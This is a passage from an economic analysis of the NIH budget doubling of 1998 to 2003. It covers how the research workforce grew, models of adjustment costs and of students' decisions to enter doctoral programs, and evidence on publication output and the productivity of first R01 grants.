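Junior faculty and other staff grew in number faster than senior faculty. Between 1999 and 2003, the number of assistant professors and instructors in the life sciences with American doctorates rose by 16%, from 17,500 to 20,300. The number in full-time posts outside the faculty, such as research associates, rose by 28%, from 9,500 to 12,200. The number of American-trained postdocs fell over the same years. A plausible explanation is that universities moved people who had trained in the 1990s into better jobs and filled the postdoc positions from abroad. This is an inference, because the data are yearly totals and do not follow individuals.

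The new junior faculty do not seem to have been especially young. According to the National Research Council, the number of American-trained life scientists aged 35 or under rose by 59% between 1993 and 2001, but the number in tenure-track posts rose by only 7%. At the leading research universities, the number in such posts fell from 618 to 543.

### Longer stays in the same posts

A laboratory can also get more experienced labor by persuading its postdocs to stay. Hur and colleagues looked for this among 3,664 postdocs in the 1995, 2001 and 2003 rounds of the Survey of Doctorate Recipients. To allow for other changes over the period, they subtracted the change among postdocs in other fields, where the NIH spends much less, from the change among biomedical postdocs (a difference-in-differences estimate).

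The average time that postdocs had spent in their current post rose by about four months in biomedicine and fell by about two months in other fields. After adjusting for age, family, working hours, university rank and other characteristics, the difference was 5.8 months (standard error 2.0), which is large compared with the average of about 27 months in the whole sample.

The effect came from US citizens, who had been in their posts about eight months longer. The estimate for postdocs on temporary visas was almost six months shorter, though the evidence for a real change was weak. Visa rules may explain the difference. One common work visa has a six-year limit, which gives its holders a reason to move on to a permanent job. Citizens can wait for a better opening as long as the grant money lasts.

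Hur and colleagues found no significant change in the number of papers per postdoc. They estimated an increase of about 9%, but the data are consistent with anything from a 3% fall to a 23% rise, so the study does not rule out a useful gain. Permanent residents were an exception and published about 44% more papers per person. However, the sample included only 492 of them, and the kind of scientist who obtained a green card may have changed between 1995 and 2001.

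The finding on longer stays needs caution for three reasons. The survey excludes people with foreign doctorates, who probably account for most of the growth in postdocs. It includes only one year of data from before the doubling, so Hur and colleagues could not check whether biomedicine was already diverging from other fields. It also records how long people have been in a post so far, which depends on how many have just arrived as well as on how long people stay. The National Research Council, drawing on an earlier analysis of the same survey, thought that American-trained PhDs might be spending less time in postdocs. Longer stays may have added some experienced labor during the doubling, but the evidence is weaker than it is for immigration.

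### What students respond to

How many trained researchers eventually arrive depends on how students decide whether to start a doctorate. Economists have two standard models of this decision.

In the cobweb model, students decide whether to enter graduate school based on the current job market. High pay draws in a large class, which graduates all at once about six years later and pushes pay down. Low pay then discourages the next students, and a shortage follows. The model is named for the cobweb-like path that prices and quantities trace around the supply and demand curves on a chart.

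The simplest version assumes that each class makes up the whole workforce. Let w be scientists' pay relative to other jobs, s the elasticity of enrollment with respect to pay, and d the size of the elasticity of employers' demand with respect to pay. Setting the supply of graduates equal to demand gives

ln w(t) = constant − (s/d) × ln w(t − 6).

The swings die out if s is smaller than d and grow if it is larger. Blume-Kohout and Clack estimate that in biomedicine s is about 3.4 and d is about 1.25. With those values, this version of the model implies that pay that was 10% too high when a class enrolled would be about 27% too low when it graduated.

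The swings are much milder in practice, because a graduating class is small compared with the existing workforce. American universities awarded an average of 8,340 biomedical PhDs a year between 1999 and 2010, while about 281,000 people worked in biomedical occupations. If pay rose by 10% and enrollment by 34%, universities would award about 2,800 more PhDs a year six years later, equal to 1% of the workforce. Five such classes would add 5%. Blume-Kohout and Clack estimated that 10% more workers lowers pay by 7.5%, so the five classes would lower it by about 4%. This is still an overshoot, and for students who enrolled during the doubling, it would come between 2005 and 2009, after the budget had stopped growing.

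The alternative model assumes rational expectations. Students try to forecast the market they will graduate into, taking into account other students making the same choice. Today's pay should then matter only as far as it helps predict future pay. Students who understood in 1999 that the budget would double by 2003 and then level off would not have rushed into graduate school.

Blume-Kohout and Clack tested the two models with yearly data on the ratio of students entering biomedical graduate programs to new bachelor's degrees in biology and chemistry. They related this ratio either to scientists' relative pay and employment in the year of entry or to the same measures six years later. Enrollment can affect pay, so they used only the changes in pay and employment that earlier changes in drug companies' research spending could predict. Those companies hire many scientists but pay for few graduate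 students.

Enrollment rose with current pay and job growth but had no detectable relation to pay or job growth six years later. This fits the cobweb model, but the evidence is not strong because there are only eight yearly observations. The lack of a relation to later pay also shows only that students forecast poorly. Even a sensible student could have been surprised by what happened to the NIH budget after 2003, and one boom and one slump are not enough to tell whether students were shortsighted or unlucky.

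Funding for students predicted new enrollment at least as well as pay did. A 1% increase in the number of NIH-supported graduate students was associated with a 0.85% increase in new enrollment, or about one new student for each additional supported place. That estimate hardly changed when Blume-Kohout and Clack replaced current pay with future pay. This suggests a simpler explanation, that universities admit the students they can pay for and professors with new grants want more students. The supply of PhDs would then overshoot regardless of what students believed about their careers.

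Enrolling more students did not reliably produce more doctorates. When the NIH-supported share of students was 1% higher in the year a class entered, the ratio of PhDs to entrants six years later was almost 2% lower. Blume-Kohout and Clack suggest that programs may have admitted weaker students, or that some students left with a master's degree when the job market worsened. Completions also fell when more support was available to students in their fifth or sixth year, perhaps because laboratories with extra money kept them on. Completions rose when more support was available in the third and fourth years. These results are even less certain than those on enrollment, since the main completion regressions use only five yearly observations. If they hold, a funding boom can delay some students' doctorates.

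### Researchers gained per 1% of funding

The next table uses the elasticity formula from the start of the report to show how much headcount grew for each 1% increase in real funding. The budget rose 66% after adjusting for inflation with the BRDPI and 76% with consumer prices. The last row combines the two NSF surveys by adding all life science postdocs to the American-trained scientists in other academic posts. The 1998 figure for those American-trained scientists is estimated as a midpoint.

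| Group | Growth, 1998–2003 | Growth per 1% of funding (BRDPI) | Growth per 1% of funding (consumer prices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postdocs, biological sciences | 18% | 0.32% | 0.29% |
| Postdocs, biological and medical sciences | 13% | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| Senior life science faculty | 10% | 0.19% | 0.17% |
| Scientists winning an R01 or similar grant in the year | 17% | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| Academic life scientists with doctorates | 16% | 0.30% | 0.27% |

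A 1% rise in real funding therefore went with a rise of roughly 0.2% to 0.3% in the number of academic researchers. Even this may overstate the effect of the funding, because the combined group in the last row also grew by 15% between 1993 and 1998, when NIH funding was rising far more slowly. Its growth barely changed during the doubling, as one would expect from the training lag, since almost everyone who finished an American doctorate in those years had enrolled before the doubling began. But American-trained postdocs were becoming scarcer after 1999, so the workforce might have grown more slowly than before if the NIH had not had the money to hire from abroad.

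These headcounts of people with doctorates leave out graduate students and technicians, whose numbers can grow faster, and any increase in the hours that professors spent on research. Blume-Kohout and Clack's estimate for a wider group of biomedical occupations, including technicians, is much higher, at about 0.97% more jobs for each 1% increase in NIH funding relative to the size of the economy. But it uses the same few years of data as their estimate for pay, and it measures how many more people employers would want if pay stayed the same.

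The NIH also pays only part of this workforce, so a nearly proportional response is hard to believe. Drug, biotechnology and medical device companies increased their yearly research budgets by $39.9 billion between 1994 and 2008, compared with $17.5 billion for the NIH, according to *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows*. The federal share is larger within universities, at a little over 63% of life science research in fiscal 2011. If the NIH paid for 60% of academic life scientists in 1998 and the number paid from other sources did not change, growth of 16% in the whole group would mean growth of 27% in the NIH-funded part. That is about 0.47% for each 1% increase in funding, after adjusting for research prices.

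## Why fast growth can cost more than slow growth

Freeman and Van Reenen argued that a rapid expansion followed by a sudden stop is an inefficient way to build a permanently larger research system, even if the new level is the right one. In their view, growth itself has a cost, separate from the salaries and supplies of the larger system, and this cost rises steeply with the speed of growth. They offered the NIH doubling as a warning to Congress, which was then considering a similar surge for the physical sciences.

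### How the stock of researchers grows

Their model comes from the economics of investment in factories and machines. It tracks the stock of active researchers from one year to the next:

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) × K(t − 1)

Here K(t) is the number of scientists doing research in year t, I(t) is the number of newly trained scientists who join that year, and δ is the share of the previous year's researchers who retire or leave. K stays constant when as many scientists join as leave, so that I = δK.

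The symbol θ stands for the share of trained scientists who do basic research in universities. The rest work in industry or government, teach, or manage. Freeman and Van Reenen defined θ but made little use of it, though it affects how quickly the number of researchers can grow. If K is 100 and θ is 25%, the country has 400 trained scientists, and raising θ to 30% would add 20 researchers without anyone starting a doctorate.

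Small changes in the number of researchers wanted produce large swings in hiring. Suppose that a country has 100 researchers and 5% leave each year, so laboratories must hire five a year to keep the number steady. To reach 166 in five equal annual steps, they must hire 18 people in the first year and 21 in the fifth. After that they need only eight a year. Hiring falls by 60% just when the country has more researchers than ever, and young scientists bear most of the loss. If the same growth takes ten years, hiring peaks at about 15 a year and then drops by 43%.

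The target of 166 matches the 66% rise in the NIH budget after adjustment for research prices. The actual workforce grew far less, so the example shows what would have happened if the number of researchers had grown as fast as the budget.

### Five years compared with ten

Expanding laboratories means constructing buildings, installing equipment, and hiring and training staff, which disrupts existing work. Freeman and Van Reenen assumed that these adjustment costs are convex, meaning that they rise more than proportionately with the size of the change in a given year. They suggested that building five laboratories at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as building one. One likely reason is that the same few experienced people have to train all the newcomers. Another is that rapid hiring bids up pay, though this seems to have added little to costs during the doubling.

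Economists often use a quadratic formula for convex costs:

cost in year t = k × (change in K)²

where k is a constant that converts disruption into money. Five steps of 13.2 researchers cost 5 × 13.2² × k, or about 871k. Ten steps of 6.6 cost 10 × 6.6² × k, or about 436k. In general, an increase of D researchers spread evenly over n years costs kD²/n, so doubling the time halves the cost. Even steps are also the cheapest way to finish by a fixed date, because moving one hire from a busy year to a quiet one saves more than it adds.

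The size of k has to be estimated from data, and Freeman and Van Reenen did not do this for the NIH. They drew the two paths in a stylized chart and wrote that the inefficiency "can be substantial", which is true if k is large.

### When speed is worth paying for

The fast path costs twice as much, but it also produces more research along the way. It reaches 166 researchers in the fifth year and stays there while the slow path catches up. Over ten years it supplies 1,528 researcher-years, 165 more than the slow path's 1,363. The extra adjustment cost is 436k, or 2.64k per additional researcher-year. The fast path is worthwhile if each additional researcher-year is worth at least 2.64k more than it costs to run.

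If adjustment on the fast path costs one year's salary for each researcher added, then 13.2k equals a year's salary and the threshold, 2.64k, is a fifth of that. In this case, anyone who thinks research is worth twice what it costs should choose the five-year path. If adjustment costs five years' salary per added researcher, the threshold rises to a full year's salary and the choice is much closer.

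Freeman and Van Reenen said that society could get more total research in the long run by increasing funding more gradually. This is consistent with the calculation. If a fixed sum is spent over several decades, slower growth leaves more money for researchers, but their work comes later. That delay may do more harm than disrupted laboratories when the research is urgent, such as work on a disease that kills many people each year or on a question that other researchers need answered before they can proceed.

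Even when research is urgent, the best plan under quadratic costs tapers off gradually instead of taking five equal steps and stopping suddenly. Let v be the value of an additional researcher-year after running costs. Moving a hire from next year to this year gains v, but it raises this year's cost by about 2k times this year's step and lowers next year's cost by about 2k times next year's step. Under the best plan, the gain equals the net cost, so each step is smaller than the one before it by v/(2k). If v equals 2k, the best plan adds 11 researchers in the first year, 10 in the second, and so on down to one in the eleventh, for a total of 66.

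| Path from 100 to 166 | Adjustment cost | Researcher-years over 11 years |
|---|---|---|
| Five equal steps | 871k | 1,694 |
| Ten equal steps | 436k | 1,529 |
| Eleven shrinking steps | 506k | 1,606 |

The shrinking steps supply 77 more researcher-years than the ten equal steps for only 70k more. The five equal steps supply another 88 researcher-years but cost another 365k, more than twice what those extra years are worth when v is 2k. If v is higher, the first step should be larger and the later steps should shrink more steeply. Congress did roughly the opposite, making the largest percentage increase in the last year of the doubling, after which growth almost stopped.

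### Is the cost of change really convex?

Whether faster growth costs more depends on the exponent in the cost formula. If each year's adjustment cost is proportional to that year's budget change raised to the power p, the five-year path costs 2^(p − 1) times as much as the ten-year path. That is twice as much when p is 2 and 41% more when p is 1.5. The two paths cost the same when p is 1, and the faster path is cheaper when p is below 1.

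Fixed costs favor faster growth. A university that needs a new animal facility pays for the whole building whether it fills the rooms in one year or six, and it can't recover the money if it changes its mind. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledged in an endnote that if research spending were mainly an irreversible fixed cost, the best path would be a sudden shift, closer to what the NIH did. They thought this unlikely, especially for a whole country. That seems reasonable for biomedicine, where thousands of laboratories can expand in different years, but less so for a field that depends on a few very large facilities.

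The two kinds of cost can also occur together. Suppose each year of expansion has a fixed cost F in addition to the quadratic cost. This adds 5F to the five-year path and 10F to the ten-year path, so the fast path is cheaper if F is more than about 87k, which is half its annual quadratic cost of 174k. Fast growth can therefore be cheaper even when its fixed costs are smaller than its quadratic costs.

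According to the same endnote, the model ignores any benefit of early findings beyond ordinary discounting. For example, a better laboratory method discovered in 2000 makes experiments in 2001 more productive, which may lead to further methods in 2002. Freeman and Van Reenen replied that such gains must eventually diminish, so rising adjustment costs will outweigh them at some point. This shows that some rate of growth is too fast, but not that a five-year doubling was. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, their 2008 article for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, they accepted that sharp increases are sometimes preferable to steady growth, but didn't say when.

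### What firms and earlier surges reveal

Most of the direct evidence on adjustment costs comes from companies. *The Financing of R&D and Innovation* (Hall and Lerner, 2009) explained why firms behave as if changes in R&D were expensive. At least half of R&D spending usually pays highly educated scientists and engineers. Much of what they know isn't written down, so the firm loses it when they leave, and projects can take years to reach the market. Firms therefore keep R&D spending steady to avoid layoffs. Hall and Lerner add the marginal cost of adjustment to the return a project must earn, alongside the cost of capital and the rate at which knowledge becomes obsolete, so a firm changing its research program quickly should accept only the more profitable projects.

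Firms also pay to avoid sudden changes in research spending. *Cash holdings and R&D smoothing* examined the boom and bust in new share issues between 1998 and 2002, almost the same years as the doubling. Young firms, which have the most trouble raising money, used their cash reserves to reduce the volatility of their R&D spending by about 75%. Holding so much cash is costly, so they presumably expected erratic spending to cost them more.

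This smoothing is some evidence that adjustment costs are convex rather than fixed, because a firm with mainly fixed costs would change its research budget rarely and in large jumps. However, most of the reasons for smoothing concern cuts. A firm loses its chemists' knowledge when it dismisses them, and hiring quickly causes no similar loss. The quadratic formula assigns the same cost to adding ten researchers as to losing ten, but the evidence from firms fits the cost of losing them better. That evidence therefore supports the complaint about the sudden end of the NIH budget's rapid growth more than the complaint about the five years of growth itself.

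Firms also respond to their own profits, and a firm can hire from its rivals, which a whole field cannot do. Studies of government programs avoid these problems, and they give less cause for concern about rapid growth. *Economic Analysis of Scientific Publications and Implications for Energy Research and Development* combined data on government support for alternative energy with data on scientific publications and concluded that the adjustment costs of large increases were of little concern at the public spending levels of the time. But energy research was much smaller than biomedicine, and a small field can double by attracting a modest share of the chemists and engineers already working elsewhere.

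*Reversing the Incredible Shrinking Energy R&D Budget*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, examined eight federal research programs whose annual spending had doubled or had grown by more than $10 billion. It counted as extra any spending above what each program would have had if it had grown at 4.3% a year, the historical growth rate of American R&D. It found little or no sign that the programs crowded out other research, and private R&D tended to be higher while they ran. This suggests that the programs did not displace other research funding, but it is weaker evidence that they did not draw scientists away from other work, since higher pay for scientists would by itself raise private spending.

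### What it takes to change a scientist's subject

A funder in a hurry can recruit scientists who work on something else. The NIH often does this with a request for applications, which sets money aside for a topic the agency has chosen. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these requests to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. In his model, scientists consider the competition before deciding whether to apply, so a large award that attracts many rivals may be worth less to an applicant than a smaller one that attracts few.

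Scientists were very reluctant to change research topics. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the research, reports that they applied mostly when the topic was close to their earlier work. The amount of money on offer had a much smaller effect. Being in the top 1% for similarity to the requested topic raised the chance of applying by roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile, so even scientists whose work was fairly close to the topic were unlikely to apply.

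In an earlier version of the paper, Myers considered a shift of one standard deviation in a scientist's research small, but getting a scientist to make it took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The published abstract gives no dollar figure, only the claim that even a small change requires a substantial amount.

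The million is grant money, and much of it still pays for research, so not all of it is waste. Myers also estimated how productive the grants were, and found that the added cost of directing research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants. The 2018 version, in which redirecting scientists also looked expensive, had judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal.

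A funder that expands a topic first attracts the scientists whose work is closest to it. To expand further, it has to recruit scientists whose work is more distant and offer more money to each, so the total cost rises more than proportionately with the number recruited. But that cost depends on how many scientists switch topics, and spreading the same switches over ten years doesn't reduce it. Slower growth helps mainly because new students can train in the topic in the meantime, so fewer established scientists have to switch.

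The difficulty of switching subjects matters less when a funder expands many subjects at once, as the NIH did, because scientists can win larger grants for the work they already do. But grants awarded in response to NIH calls for proposals also became more common during the doubling, so the agency did use part of the new money to ask scientists to change subjects.

Changing fields also puts young people at a disadvantage, even before they have a reputation to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programs were less likely to get in if they came from another discipline. A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline appeared to remove about three-quarters of this disadvantage. Among those who enrolled, the switchers were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. Some of the difficulty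 seems to come from a lack of training, which a larger budget doesn't quickly fix.

The balance can be different when a field is changing fast. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) measured how closely scientists' new work resembled their earlier work during the rise of deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. Scientists who stayed close to their old subjects published more throughout the period, but after 2013 those who moved further away were cited more by other scientists. Scientists chose whether to move, so those who moved may have been more capable already. Still, anyone counting only papers would have seen the moves as a loss and missed the greater influence of the work.

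### Proposals for smoother funding

Freeman and Van Reenen wanted Congress to give up targets such as doubling a budget. It could instead choose a ratio of R&D to gross domestic product and raise funding smoothly until the country reached it. When a target is set in dollars, slower growth also means a smaller real increase, because prices rise in the meantime. If research prices rise 3.4% a year, as they did during the NIH doubling, a budget that doubles over five years buys about 69% more research inputs at the end, compared with about 43% more if it doubles over ten. A target ratio would separate the size of the increase from its speed, although Congress would still have to decide how quickly to reach it, and a recession would lower the dollar amount that the ratio implied.

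Congress also sets budgets a year at a time, so no target binds it for long. Freeman and Van Reenen therefore suggested that universities save during the good years. Each grant would include an extra overhead payment that the university would have to put in a stabilization fund. When federal spending leveled off, the fund would provide bridge support for researchers who had lost their grants or were waiting for new ones.

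They did not say how large the payments should be, but NIH totals allow a rough estimate. The agency awarded about $85 billion in research grants between fiscal 1999 and 2003. If universities had saved 5% of that, they would have had about $4.3 billion by the end, ignoring interest. This would have covered an annual shortfall of 5% of the 2003 level of awards for almost four years. Saving would also have slowed the boom slightly, since universities would have had 5% less to spend on research as the budget rose.

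Their other proposal was to divert part of the tax credits that companies receive for R&D into a fund for basic research. The fund could provide steady support even when the federal budget fluctuated, but diverting the credits would reduce support for applied research, which they encourage. Freeman and Van Reenen thought the effects of both proposals were hard to predict from the available evidence.

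A stabilization fund works best when the shortfall is temporary. If Congress lets the budget stagnate for a decade, the fund runs out and the laboratories shrink anyway. But by then, some newer researchers would have had time to finish their projects or find other work, and universities could have reduced their hiring.

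## What happened to research output during the doubling

If rapid growth wasted much of the money, as Freeman and Van Reenen feared, American biomedicine should have produced little more research after 1998 than it would have anyway. They found it hard to see clear evidence in the publication record that the doubling had significantly sped up discovery, though they reported that most scientists believed it had.

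### Counting papers

In *Is the NIH budget saturated?* (2007), Frederick Sachs, a biophysicist at the University at Buffalo, compared the number of papers from American laboratories with the number from other countries, where research budgets had not doubled. He counted papers matching the keyword "biology" in Web of Science, a large index of journals. If the NIH's money had raised American output quickly, the American count should have grown faster than the foreign count, but it didn't. Searches for "neuron", "RNA", "DNA" and "disease" gave similar results. American output also didn't fall after 2003, when the budget flattened.

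The method could detect large changes, such as the increase of about 40% a year in Chinese papers on neurons over the same period. American papers on neurons increased by 2.9% a year from 1996 to 1999 and by 3.6% a year from 1999 to 2005. This is a slight acceleration, although Sachs took it as a sign that funding had no effect. At the earlier rate, American laboratories would have published about 4% fewer of these papers in 2005 than they did.

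Freeman and Van Reenen looked at whether biomedicine's share of American scientific articles rose along with its share of the country's basic research budget. The table uses figures from Science and Engineering Indicators' *U.S. S&E articles, by field and sector* (2008).

| American articles | 1995 | 1998 | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and medical sciences | 106,019 | 104,478 | 109,109 | 115,632 |
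| All other fields | 88,236 | 85,335 | 93,366 | 98,925 |
| Biomedical share | 54.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% | 53.9% |

Between 1998 and 2003, the number of biomedical articles rose by 4.4% and the number in other fields by 9.4%. All of the biomedical growth came in 2003, as the 2002 count of 101,492 was almost 3% below the 1998 count. In *Changing U.S. Output of Scientific Articles*, a study for the NSF, Hill, Rapoport and colleagues (2007) noted a similar jump across American science in 2003 and thought it might partly reflect how quickly the index had added new papers.

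American article counts had levelled off before the doubling began. Figures from the National Science Foundation show that articles in biomedical research increased by 3.6% a year between 1988 and 1995 and fell by 0.2% a year between 1996 and 2003. Growth in clinical medicine slowed from 2.1% to 0.6%. Hill and colleagues dated the change in both fields to 1995 and found a similar flattening in most other fields, even though money and staff were still increasing. Within each field, they found that federal funding and article counts two years later generally did not rise and fall together.

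According to Scientific American's *Diminishing returns?*, Javitz, Grimes and colleagues (2010) studied the 200 leading American research universities for the NSF and calculated that the resources behind 100 papers in 2001 would have produced 129 in 1990. If biomedicine was also producing fewer papers from the same resources, its output might have fallen without the doubling, and a flat count could conceal a real gain. But other fields had the same decline, and their output recovered more strongly after 1998 without a doubling.

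McNally's *2012 American Society for Clinical Investigation Presidential Address* credits the NIH budget doubling, in a chart caption, with "effectively doubling scientific output". The chart shows the number of papers published each year since 1950 that a search for "cancer" or "cardiovascular" finds in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature. Those searches also find papers from Europe and Asia, where output was growing quickly, so the chart cannot show the effect of NIH funding.

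### What the counts can hide

An NIH institute director suggested to Sachs that the papers were still to come. Sachs replied that the delay would have to be longer than ten years, and that the NIH can't expect such delays because it awards grants for three to five years. His reply overstates the delay needed, because half of the increase in the annual budget came in fiscal 2002 and 2003. A laboratory that won a five-year grant in 2003 would have published much of the resulting work after his data ended.

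Some of the money also went into buildings, which take years to affect output. Medical schools pledged $3.2 billion for new research buildings from 1990 to 1997 and $15 billion over the next ten years. *Does more money lead to more innovation?* (Lerchenmueller, 2018) takes these figures from a book by the economist Paula Stephan.

Dividing credit for papers also makes biomedical output appear to grow more slowly. The NSF figures split each article among the institutions that wrote it, so a paper by two American universities and one French one counts as two-thirds of an American article. When Americans write more papers with foreign researchers, the American count can stay flat even though they contribute to more papers. Across all fields, American output grew by 0.6% a year between 1992 and 2003 with divided credit and by 1.2% with full credit for every paper. Hill and colleagues found that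 the choice of method made more difference in biomedical research and clinical medicine than in most fields.

Sachs thought that rising paper counts reflected publishers' activity more than scientists', because the number of indexed journals grew from 4,500 to 6,500 between 1994 and 2006. If so, even the modest growth in American papers may overstate the growth in research. But space in the leading journals is limited, so better American work may have displaced other papers without adding to the total. The growth of the index does not explain why American output went flat, since Hill and colleagues saw much the same pattern in a fixed set of journals.

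Counting papers also gives a major discovery the same weight as a routine result. Sachs doubted that papers had become twice as good since 1996 but admitted that this was hard to judge. He suggested that the NIH could find out from its own records, since its reviewers score tens of thousands of proposals a year. But the scores might not show whether papers improved, because reviewers compare proposals with others from the same period and may raise their standards as a field improves.

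In Issues in Science and Technology, Freeman and Van Reenen concluded that the doubling did not seem to have produced "a dramatic outpouring of high-quality research", and that the data were consistent with a surge achieving less than a gradual increase would have. But the data hardly support that comparison, since the number of biomedical articles fell by 1.5% between 1995 and 1998, when the NIH budget was growing gradually.

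### Whether a first grant achieved less

Lerchenmueller, then at Yale, followed individual scientists because he considered national totals too noisy. He asked whether winning a first R01 grant raised a scientist's output as much near the end of the doubling as it had before. The study circulated as a working paper in July 2018 and seems not to have been published in a journal.

He took 2,051 scientists who won their first R01 between 1995 and 1997 and 2,868 who won it between 2001 and 2003. He matched each winner with about two scientists who had not yet won an R01 but had received other NIH money, usually a postdoctoral or career development grant, which brought the sample to 14,547 people. Matched scientists were of the same sex and fell into the same fifth of the sample on papers per year, citations per paper, the novelty of their work, and their institution's success in winning R01s.

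He then measured the number of papers, citations per paper, and novelty over the next five years. The novelty score uses the subject keywords that librarians at the National Library of Medicine assign to each paper. A paper scores higher if more of its keyword pairs have never appeared before, and if it is in a more influential journal.

The calculation is a difference-in-differences, like the one Hur and colleagues used for postdocs:

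effect = (winners − matched scientists, 2001–03) − (winners − matched scientists, 1995–97),

with every outcome in logarithms. The first bracket is the advantage that went with a grant near the end of the doubling, and the second is the advantage before it.

Comparing scientists who won R01s before and during the doubling isolates the effect of the NIH's larger budget only if they did not choose which period to apply in. Lerchenmueller argued that they had little choice. Winners had been publishing for about eight and a half years on average, so someone ready for an R01 in 1996 would have been unusually senior by 2002, and someone ready in 2002 would have been too junior in 1996. Hur and colleagues also cite evidence that biomedical scientists did not foresee the size or speed of the increase.

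Winners' advantage over their matches shrank on all three measures. Winners published about 2.6 times as many papers before the doubling and about 2.2 times as many near its end, a drop of 14%. Their advantage fell by 16% in citations per paper and by 9% in novelty.

Lerchenmueller described these results as 14% fewer papers, 16% fewer citations and 9% less novelty. These figures are easy to misread as a fall in what grant winners produced. The next table shows his averages converted back from logarithms.

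| Outcome over five years | R01 winners, before → late in doubling | Matched scientists, before → late in doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 18.0 → 18.7 (+4%) | 5.2 → 6.2 (+19%) |
| Citations per paper | 11.1 → 11.1 (no change) | 5.0 → 5.9 (+19%) |
| Change in novelty score | −16% | −10% |

Winners published slightly more papers than before, and each paper received as many citations as before. Their advantage over the matched scientists narrowed because the matched scientists improved. Lerchenmueller wrote that this improvement did not cause the narrowing, but his own averages for papers and citations indicate that it did. Novelty was the only measure that fell among the winners, and it also fell among the matched scientists.

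The doubling may also have helped the matched scientists. They worked at the same universities, often in laboratories that other NIH grants supported, and may have had more equipment and more colleagues to write papers with. If so, the calculation subtracts part of the benefit of the extra money, which could have raised everyone's output even as the advantage of winning an R01 shrank.

### Safer projects and other explanations

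Lerchenmueller's explanation is that easier funding made scientists more cautious. An ambitious project may be the best way to stand out when a funder accepts one proposal in ten, but a solid project is enough when it accepts one in three. The best scientists can produce solid proposals most reliably, so they have the most to gain from choosing safe projects.

He tested this by comparing scientists whose earlier records ranked in the top fifth with everyone else. The advantage of a grant shrank most for the top fifth. He reasoned that it should have shrunk by similar amounts at all levels if the NIH had simply funded weaker proposals.

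| Fall in the advantage of a first R01 | Top fifth | Other four-fifths |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 20% | 12% |
| Citations per paper | 23% | 12% |
| Novelty | 15% | 5% |

These estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two groups overlap on all three measures. In a rough test that treats the groups as independent, the difference in novelty is borderline significant and the other two differences are compatible with chance.

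The drop in novelty fits the theory, but the drop in papers is harder to explain, because a scientist who switches from a risky project to a safe one should be more likely to have something to publish. By contrast, Stephen Strittmatter, a Yale neurologist, told legislators that his laboratory had discovered an important receptor molecule during the doubling, when he and others were more willing to take risks (The Scientist's *Looming crisis from NIH budget*). His account is a single case, and he was speaking to the people who set the NIH's budget.

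It isn't clear that a first grant became much easier to win. Lerchenmueller cites a rise of about a third in the success rate for all NIH research project grants, but in the table that Freeman and Van Reenen reproduce, the rate for applicants seeking their first R01 or equivalent grant was 21.3% in 1998 and 20.5% in 2003. That rate may have been lower in 1995, when Lerchenmueller's first group begins, but it did not improve while the budget was growing fastest.

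The mix of winners may also have changed. The number of first R01s in Lerchenmueller's data rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,000 a year, while the count of first R01s and equivalents in Freeman and Van Reenen's table rose only from 1,484 to 1,720. The two counts probably differ because in 1998 the NIH abolished the R29, a smaller grant for new investigators that it had counted as equivalent to an R01. If so, some of the later R01 winners would have received an R29 a few years earlier. Lerchenmueller found that the same features of a publication record predicted success in both periods, but publication records do not capture everything about an applicant.

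Larger projects could also explain the declines. The average first R01 grew by 16%, to about $307,500 a year, and a bigger project may take longer to produce its main papers. Accounting for grant size increases the declines to 20% for papers, 21% for citations and 10% for novelty. Those figures describe what would have happened if grants had stayed the same size. Because the doubling made grants larger, the original 14%, 16% and 9% are the better guide to it.

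The timing of the two groups is the most serious problem. A scientist in the "before" group who won a grant in 1997 did most of the next five years' work while the budget was doubling. One in the "after" group who won in 2003 did that work after growth had stopped, when a first R01 was coming up for renewal against much tougher competition. Caution among the later winners could equally have come from the fear of losing a grant or from the ease of getting one, and the two explanations have opposite implications for a funder.

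### University spending, drugs and Sampat's verdict

The doubling had a clearer effect on university research spending. Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood (2014), in *University R&D Funding Strategies in a Changing Federal Funding Environment*, estimated that each federal dollar a university received during the doubling brought in another $0.26 of research money from other sources. Their earlier working paper, *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D* (2009), put the figure at $0.33. The effect was stronger at institutions that had done less research, perhaps because other funders took a federal grant as a sign of quality.

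These results are evidence against the idea that universities used NIH money to replace their other research funding. They also make the flat publication record a little more puzzling, because total spending on biomedical research at universities rose by more than the federal grants did. Some of the matching money may have gone into the new buildings.

Sampat's *Doubling Down* reports that NIH funding contributed to the late stages of about a quarter of important drugs and had indirect links to nearly all of them, such as patents citing publicly funded work. But a company can cite a paper it did not need, and these figures do not show how many drugs the extra money added. Sampat wanted to know how crucial the public research was, and what private firms contributed, before predicting what a larger NIH budget would do for medicine.

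He judged the effects of the doubling "mixed, at best". The doubling expanded the life sciences and academic medical centers, but annual budgets pressed the NIH to spend quickly, and the boom did little to address long-standing complaints about the agency, such as that its reviewers were cautious and biased against newcomers. He suspected this was bad for innovative research. He relied partly on Freeman and Van Reenen's 2008 article, so his verdict is not fully independent of theirs.

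Sampat also complained that nobody had learned much about how to spend the money well, even though the NIH budget had grown a thousandfold in real terms since the Second World War. He recommended combining any future increase with experiments, including randomized trials of different ways to review proposals. Researchers have the data to study the effects of NIH funding. As Sampat pointed out in *Taking Stock*, they can link NIH grants to papers and patents, and patents to approved drugs, more easily than in most fields.

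### The range of short-run elasticities

To give a rough estimate of the short-run elasticity, the next table compares growth in articles with the real rise in the NIH budget (66% by the BRDPI, 76% by consumer prices). Some rows use later articles to allow for publication delays, and some average two years to reduce the effect of jumps in the index.

| American biomedical articles | Growth | Elasticity (BRDPI) | Elasticity (consumer prices) |
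|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 to 2003 | 4.4% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 1998 to 2005 | 10.7% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
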